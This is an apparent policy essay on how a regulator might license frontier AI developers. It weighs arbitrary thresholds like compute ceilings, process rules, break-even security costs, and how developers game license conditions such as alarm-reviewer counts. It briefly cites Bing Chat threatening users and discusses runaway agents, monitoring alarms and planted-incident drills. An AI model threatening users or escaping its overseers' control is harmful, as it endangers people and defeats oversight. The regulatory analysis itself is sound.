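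Rules suit activities that happen often, while standards suit rare and varied ones. Frontier AI therefore looks better suited to standards, since it has about ten developers, a few dozen decisions a year and methods that change within months. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) adds that for licenses the difference between rules and standards "may be moot", because either way the official decides before the activity starts.

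Both points understate the value of published rules for frontier AI, because developers design their data centers years before they apply to train a particular model. Kaplow's analysis covers this case, since it still applies wherever a later decision affects what people do beforehand. The regulator should therefore publish detailed requirements for buildings and hardware early, and can leave a looser standard for things a company can change in a week, such as the wording of its risk plan.

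If the regulator gives written reasons for its first decisions under the looser standard, those reasons will become something like rules for later applicants, as precedents do in court. Kaplow is skeptical of learning from cases in this way, because a regulator usually learns more from one study commissioned at the start than from waiting for a handful of cases.

That advice assumes that somebody can carry out the study. An environmental agency can pay chemists to find out how much of a solvent makes water unsafe, but nobody knows how to run the equivalent study for compute. A compute ceiling would therefore be very easy to look up and apply, but no evidence would support the number chosen.

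### Every line is a little arbitrary

Defenders of licensing can reply that no legal line is exact. A minimum driving age of 16 treats people born a day apart differently. Schauer mentions a US statute that, through an obvious drafting mistake, required people to file a document before December 31. Some filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held that they were too late. If a rule were arbitrary whenever there was no reason for its exact cutoff, every deadline, tax bracket and speed limit would be arbitrary.

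This reply refutes the weakest version of the objection, which is that a regulator who requires developers to catch 90% of planted incidents must explain why 89% isn't enough.

Regulators who set a percentage threshold have to explain why it isn't 50% or 99.9%. A legislature that sets the driving age at 16 could reasonably have chosen 15 or 18, but crash records show that 9 or 40 would be unreasonable. The choice is arbitrary only within a range that evidence has narrowed. Proposed ceilings on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand, and no record shows that either end is unreasonable. It is normal for a law to have no reason for the exact number it sets, but having no reason for the order of magnitude is a much more serious problem.

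### Drawing lines in the dark

In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2021) describes a hundred women lined up by height. Somebody has to mark where "tall" begins but doesn't know what the mark is for. The mark might pick out those who can reach a certain shelf or those who could play professional basketball. Without knowing its purpose, the person has no good way to choose where to put it.

Most of Kolber's examples are about criminal law. In many American states, a reckless driver who kills someone is guilty of manslaughter, or of murder if the recklessness was extreme. The jury decides which it was, usually without knowing how much longer the sentence for murder is. Kolber argues that nobody can meaningfully draw a line like this without either a shared way of representing amounts of recklessness or some knowledge of the consequences of drawing it in different places. By contrast, a company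 deciding how many widgets to buy may have a financial model that predicts its profit at each quantity, so it can see what it would gain or lose by moving the line.

Applying Kolber's argument to AI licenses extends it, and the problem there is in one way worse. Judges know the sentences they keep from the jury, but nobody has the information that is missing for frontier AI. A regulator can say exactly what 10^26 FLOP is and what will happen to a company that exceeds it, but not how many disasters it would prevent by lowering the ceiling to 10^25. A precise unit doesn't help much in choosing the ceiling, just as a tape measure wouldn't help someone decide what height counts as "tall".

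Kolber's argument applies most strongly to compute ceilings, but it also applies to a requirement to withstand attacks by the most capable states, a fixed share of the budget for safety research, and a rule that a developer loses its license after a certain number of late reports. The test-score limits in developers' own safety frameworks are no less vulnerable to it, and a regulator that approves such a limit has no better basis for judging it than the company that chose it.

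Other levels avoid arbitrariness because they serve a more immediate purpose than preventing catastrophe, and the regulator can check whether they achieve it. Examples include a minimum number of alarm reviewers and a trigger meant to identify the leading developers.

A critic will ask who chose these conditions and why. Schauer points out that the purpose behind a rule usually serves a deeper purpose, which can be questioned too. The regulator wants 14 reviewers so that somebody reads every alarm, wants every alarm read in order to stop a runaway agent quickly, and wants to stop the agent in order to prevent serious harm. The applicant can ask why at each step, so the arbitrariness objection does move from each purpose to the one behind it.

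But some steps are much easier to justify than others. Someone who thinks AI will never do anything worse than break into a Medicare statistics portal and someone who expects it to kill millions of people can both agree that companies should read their alarms. A compute ceiling has no intermediate purpose that both would accept, so its defenders have to argue directly from the size of a training run to the chance of a catastrophe.

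### Would a sliding scale help?

Kolber's main remedy is to make the law smoother, so that a small change in someone's conduct makes only a small change in the result. For example, many American states used to deny compensation to accident victims who were even slightly at fault. Most now reduce the payment in proportion to the victim's share of the blame, so a small error in judging fault that could once have cost a victim the whole payment now changes it only slightly.

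An arbitrary threshold does less harm when missing it leads to extra conditions instead of an abrupt refusal. Suppose a regulator requires 250 security controls, and later evidence shows that 235 would have been enough. If it refuses every applicant below 250, it will have shut out careful companies unnecessarily. If it instead licenses a company with 240, but adds monthly inspections and a limit on the size of its training runs, the same mistake takes up some inspectors' time and causes some delay. The regulator still has no better reason for choosing 250, but a weaker reason is enough because the consequences of missing the threshold are milder.

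A sliding scale won't work everywhere, since a company can't usefully publish half of a model's weights. A scale also requires cases that can be ranked. *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021) argues that when several criteria matter at once, in-between cases generally can't be ranked, so courts treat each case as wholly one thing or wholly another.

Fitness is the condition most exposed to this problem. Suppose a regulator ranks three invented developers on honesty, competence and past record.

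| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honesty** | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| **Competence** | Birch | Cedar | Alder |
| **Past record** | Cedar | Alder | Birch |

Alder beats Birch on two of the three criteria, Birch beats Cedar on two, and Cedar beats Alder on two. If the regulator compares them by counting criteria, each developer is fitter than one rival and less fit than the other, so they can't be ranked. The regulator could produce a ranking by giving honesty more weight, but it would have to justify that weight. A short list of facts that disqualify an applicant avoids the need for a ranking, but it is as abrupt as anything Kolber criticizes.

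Kolber accepts that an abrupt line is sometimes worth having because it is easy to apply. A police officer deciding whether an arrest needs a warrant can ask whether the crime is a felony or a misdemeanor, without weighing how serious it is. An AI regulator has less need of such shortcuts because it has only about ten developers to consider and months to consider each one.

### Do rules about process escape the objection?

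In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. The researchers accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

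The first of two reasons for the argument is that evidence won't simply accumulate if governments wait. Companies publish what suits them. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining what went wrong. Researchers study the harms that are easy to measure, and they have nothing to study when a kind of disaster has never happened. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer may find the document later. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about this. If every developer had to document its risks, staying silent would no longer be the safest legal course.

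The other argument is that process rules impose little burden. If a compute threshold is badly placed, some companies will register models that didn't need registering. Casper and colleagues agree that compute is a poor measure of danger, but they call this risk "practically negligible" compared with the possible harms of AI.

Casper and colleagues make a good case for much of what a license might require, including incident reports, basic facts about large training runs and written risk plans. But they are not defending a license. Most of their 15 goals for governments involve developers documenting something or making documents available, and none requires permission to train or release a model. If a regulator enforces a process rule by refusing permission, a company that fails the rule can't operate, so a rule about how companies work also decides whether they can.

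That alone doesn't defeat the argument, since most process rules end in a prohibition for anyone who defies them. A food company that refuses to print labels can't sell its food either. People accept this because any company can print a label and can tell whether it has done so. The low-cost premise can still hold for a license if any developer can meet the condition and can tell whether it has.

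Several of these conditions can be expensive or impossible to meet. Documenting security measures, as Casper and colleagues propose, is cheap, but a license might require developers to build isolated networks, which is very expensive. A risk plan may be cheap to write, but if an official can reject it as inadequate, the official is in effect deciding whether the model may exist. A developer that publishes its weights can't comply with a weight-security rule without changing its business, and a company with a bad record can't change its past conduct.

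Mistakes also cost more once permission depends on the paperwork, even if the documentation rule itself stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rule costs a developer $2 million a year in staff time and that the licensing office wrongly rejects one filing in 20. If each wrong rejection delays a release by two months, and the new model would earn $100 million a month, the expected cost of the office's mistakes is 5% of $200 million, or $10 million. That is five times the cost of the paperwork. A fixed period for correcting errors, during which the developer may continue, would remove most of that cost.

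Casper and colleagues answer two objections of this kind, but a license weakens both answers. The first objection is that their goals are burdensome, and they reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding ones. That doesn't help a newcomer, and companies can withdraw such commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause. The second objection is that process rules lead to stricter ones, and they reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. Under a license, officials already have the power to refuse and can start using it without persuading anyone.

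It is better to ask how burdensome a rule would be if the danger turned out to be small. The distinction between "what" and "how" tracks this only roughly, because some substantive rules would be less burdensome than some process rules.

### A break-even calculation

A regulator can put that question in numbers without knowing how dangerous a model is. Everything in the following example is invented. A developer faces a 5% chance each year that someone steals its best model. A security measure costing $200 million a year would cut that to 3%. A further level of security, costing another $2 billion a year, would cut it to 2%. The regulator works out how bad a theft would have to be for each measure to pay for itself:

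*break-even loss = yearly cost ÷ reduction in the yearly chance of theft*

The figure for the first measure is $200 million ÷ 0.02, or $10 billion. For the further level, it is $2 billion ÷ 0.01, or $200 billion.

The regulator only needs to judge whether the loss is above or below the break-even figure. Suppose the main worry is that a thief would use the model to cause a $1 trillion disaster. The first measure is worth its cost if at least one theft in 100 would lead to such a disaster, and the further level only if at least one in five would.

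| Chance that a theft leads to a $1 trillion disaster | Expected loss per theft | Yearly gain or loss from the first measure | Yearly gain or loss from the further level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 billion | −$0.1 billion | −$1.95 billion |
| 2% | $20 billion | +$0.2 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | +$1.8 billion | −$1 billion |
| 30% | $300 billion | +$5.8 billion | +$1 billion |

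The first measure is worth its cost in three of the four rows, so people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of fifteen could still agree to require it. If the skeptics in the top row are right, requiring it wastes $100 million a year. The further level is worth its cost only in the bottom row, and it wastes nearly $2 billion a year if the skeptics are right. To require the further level, the regulator has to decide whose estimate of the danger is right, a decision that a validated capability test was supposed to inform.

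If the regulator had considered both measures as a single package, it would have found that they cost $2.2 billion for a reduction of three points, which breaks even at a loss of about $73 billion. Someone who put the loss at $100 billion would have approved the package. But for that person, the first measure alone has a net benefit of $1.8 billion a year, and adding the further level lowers the total to $0.8 billion. RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a regulator could easily make this mistake by comparing the highest level with no security at all, when it should compare each level with the one below it.

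The calculation also shows when a license is needed. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $4 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $8 billion. The measure saves the developer an expected $80 million a year, so it won't spend $200 million on it. The expected saving for everyone, including the developer, is $240 million, so the public is better off if the law requires the measure. A developer that would lose more than $10 billion from a theft would buy the measure without a legal requirement.

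The weakest input is the reduction in the chance of theft, which nobody has measured for any security regime. If the first measure cuts the chance by half a percentage point instead of two, its break-even loss rises to $40 billion, and it is worth its cost in only two rows. Engineers can improve this estimate by attacking the system, but they have no comparable way of learning what a thief would do with the model. The cost is the easiest figure to check, although a developer that wants to avoid a measure has a reason to exaggerate its cost, so a regulator should compare the developer's claims with what other developers paid.

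Some people will object that $1 trillion is far too low for the worst case. If a stolen model could cause $1 quadrillion of damage, the further level is worth its cost if more than one theft in 5,000 would do so. Anyone can justify any precaution, including a ban on training such models, by assuming enough damage, so the arithmetic doesn't give the regulator a stopping point. Similarly, a skeptic can defeat any rule by assuming a small enough chance.

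### Conditions that survive the disagreement

Required levels that remain justified under rival estimates of the danger tend to be cheap compared with what a developer already spends, and useful against ordinary trouble as well as catastrophe. For example, 31 people reading alarms at $200,000 each would cost $6.2 million a year. If their work cut the yearly chance of a serious incident by one percentage point, it would pay for itself whenever such an incident would cost more than $620 million. Even a regulator who doesn't believe in runaway superintelligence could think that an AI agent out of control in someone's computer systems might do that much damage.

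By the same reasoning, a regulator could defend requiring developers to:

- declare the size of a large training run and keep to it
- protect weights against criminals and disgruntled employees
- keep logs that agents can't alter, and report incidents promptly
- give a named person the power to stop a run
- tell the regulator the truth

A requirement to withstand attacks by the most capable states does not hold in this way. Neither does a fixed research share or a refusal based on a model's score on an unvalidated test. Each could still be right. If the people in the bottom row of the table are correct, failing to require the strongest security would be a terrible mistake. But a regulator that imposed any of these conditions would be acting on one side's estimate of the risk, and a developer on the other side could fairly object that the regulator had given it an opinion rather than a reason.

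A compute ceiling is even harder to assess, because the value of the models it forbids is as uncertain as its benefit.

### What happens once companies aim at the rule

A condition can also be a good sign of safety until a license depends on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

A developer can meet a rule requiring enough reviewers to read every alarm by raising fewer alarms. Suppose it has 10,000 alarms a month and only ten reviewers. It can comply without hiring anyone by making its monitor less sensitive, so that it raises 3,000 alarms, which ten people can read. If the original alarms included 80 real incidents and the less sensitive monitor catches only 50 of them, the company has become less safe even though its honestly reported staffing figures have improved.

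The regulator could catch this by planting incidents, because the quieter monitor would miss more of them. The two conditions protect each other, which is a reason to have both even if each is imperfect.

Advance notice makes gaming easier. Kaplow observes that a more specific rule may help people evade taxes, so some uncertainty or complexity may be desirable. Where people report on themselves, as taxpayers do and AI developers would, a more precise rule can also lead them to study their own conduct only to work out how best to report it. But leaving the rule uncertain conflicts with the first of the four questions, since an applicant who can't know the rule in advance has a fair complaint.

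Schools deal with the same conflict by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. An AI regulator could announce that developers must catch 90% of planted incidents within a day, without saying what the incidents will be or when it will plant them. It could also announce that it will sample alarm records, without saying from which month. Applicants would know the criterion and could prepare only by getting better at meeting it.

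Secrecy won't help if a company can meet a requirement without achieving its purpose, as it can with job titles and documents. A risk plan written only to get a license may never influence a decision. But a device that limits how fast data can leave the building makes the weights harder to steal, whatever the company's motive for installing it. A working off switch is also useful regardless of motive. A regulator that expects gaming should therefore put more weight on measures that work even when the company doesn't care about them, and use documents mainly to find out whom to question.

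Gaming also makes the evidence less reliable over time. Researchers find that a measure predicts accidents by studying companies that had no special reason to distort it. If a license depended on that measure, companies would have such a reason, and the measure might no longer predict accidents. The regulator therefore has to keep revising its conditions, as the NIH eventually did with its gene-splicing rules, though for a different reason.

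If the planted incidents change every year, developers can't train for them, but the regulator can't tell whether a better score means better monitoring or an easier drill. The regulator could keep a second, smaller set of drills unchanged each year and never use the results in licensing decisions. Developers would have little reason to prepare for drills that couldn't affect their licenses, so the results would remain a fairer measure of their monitoring.
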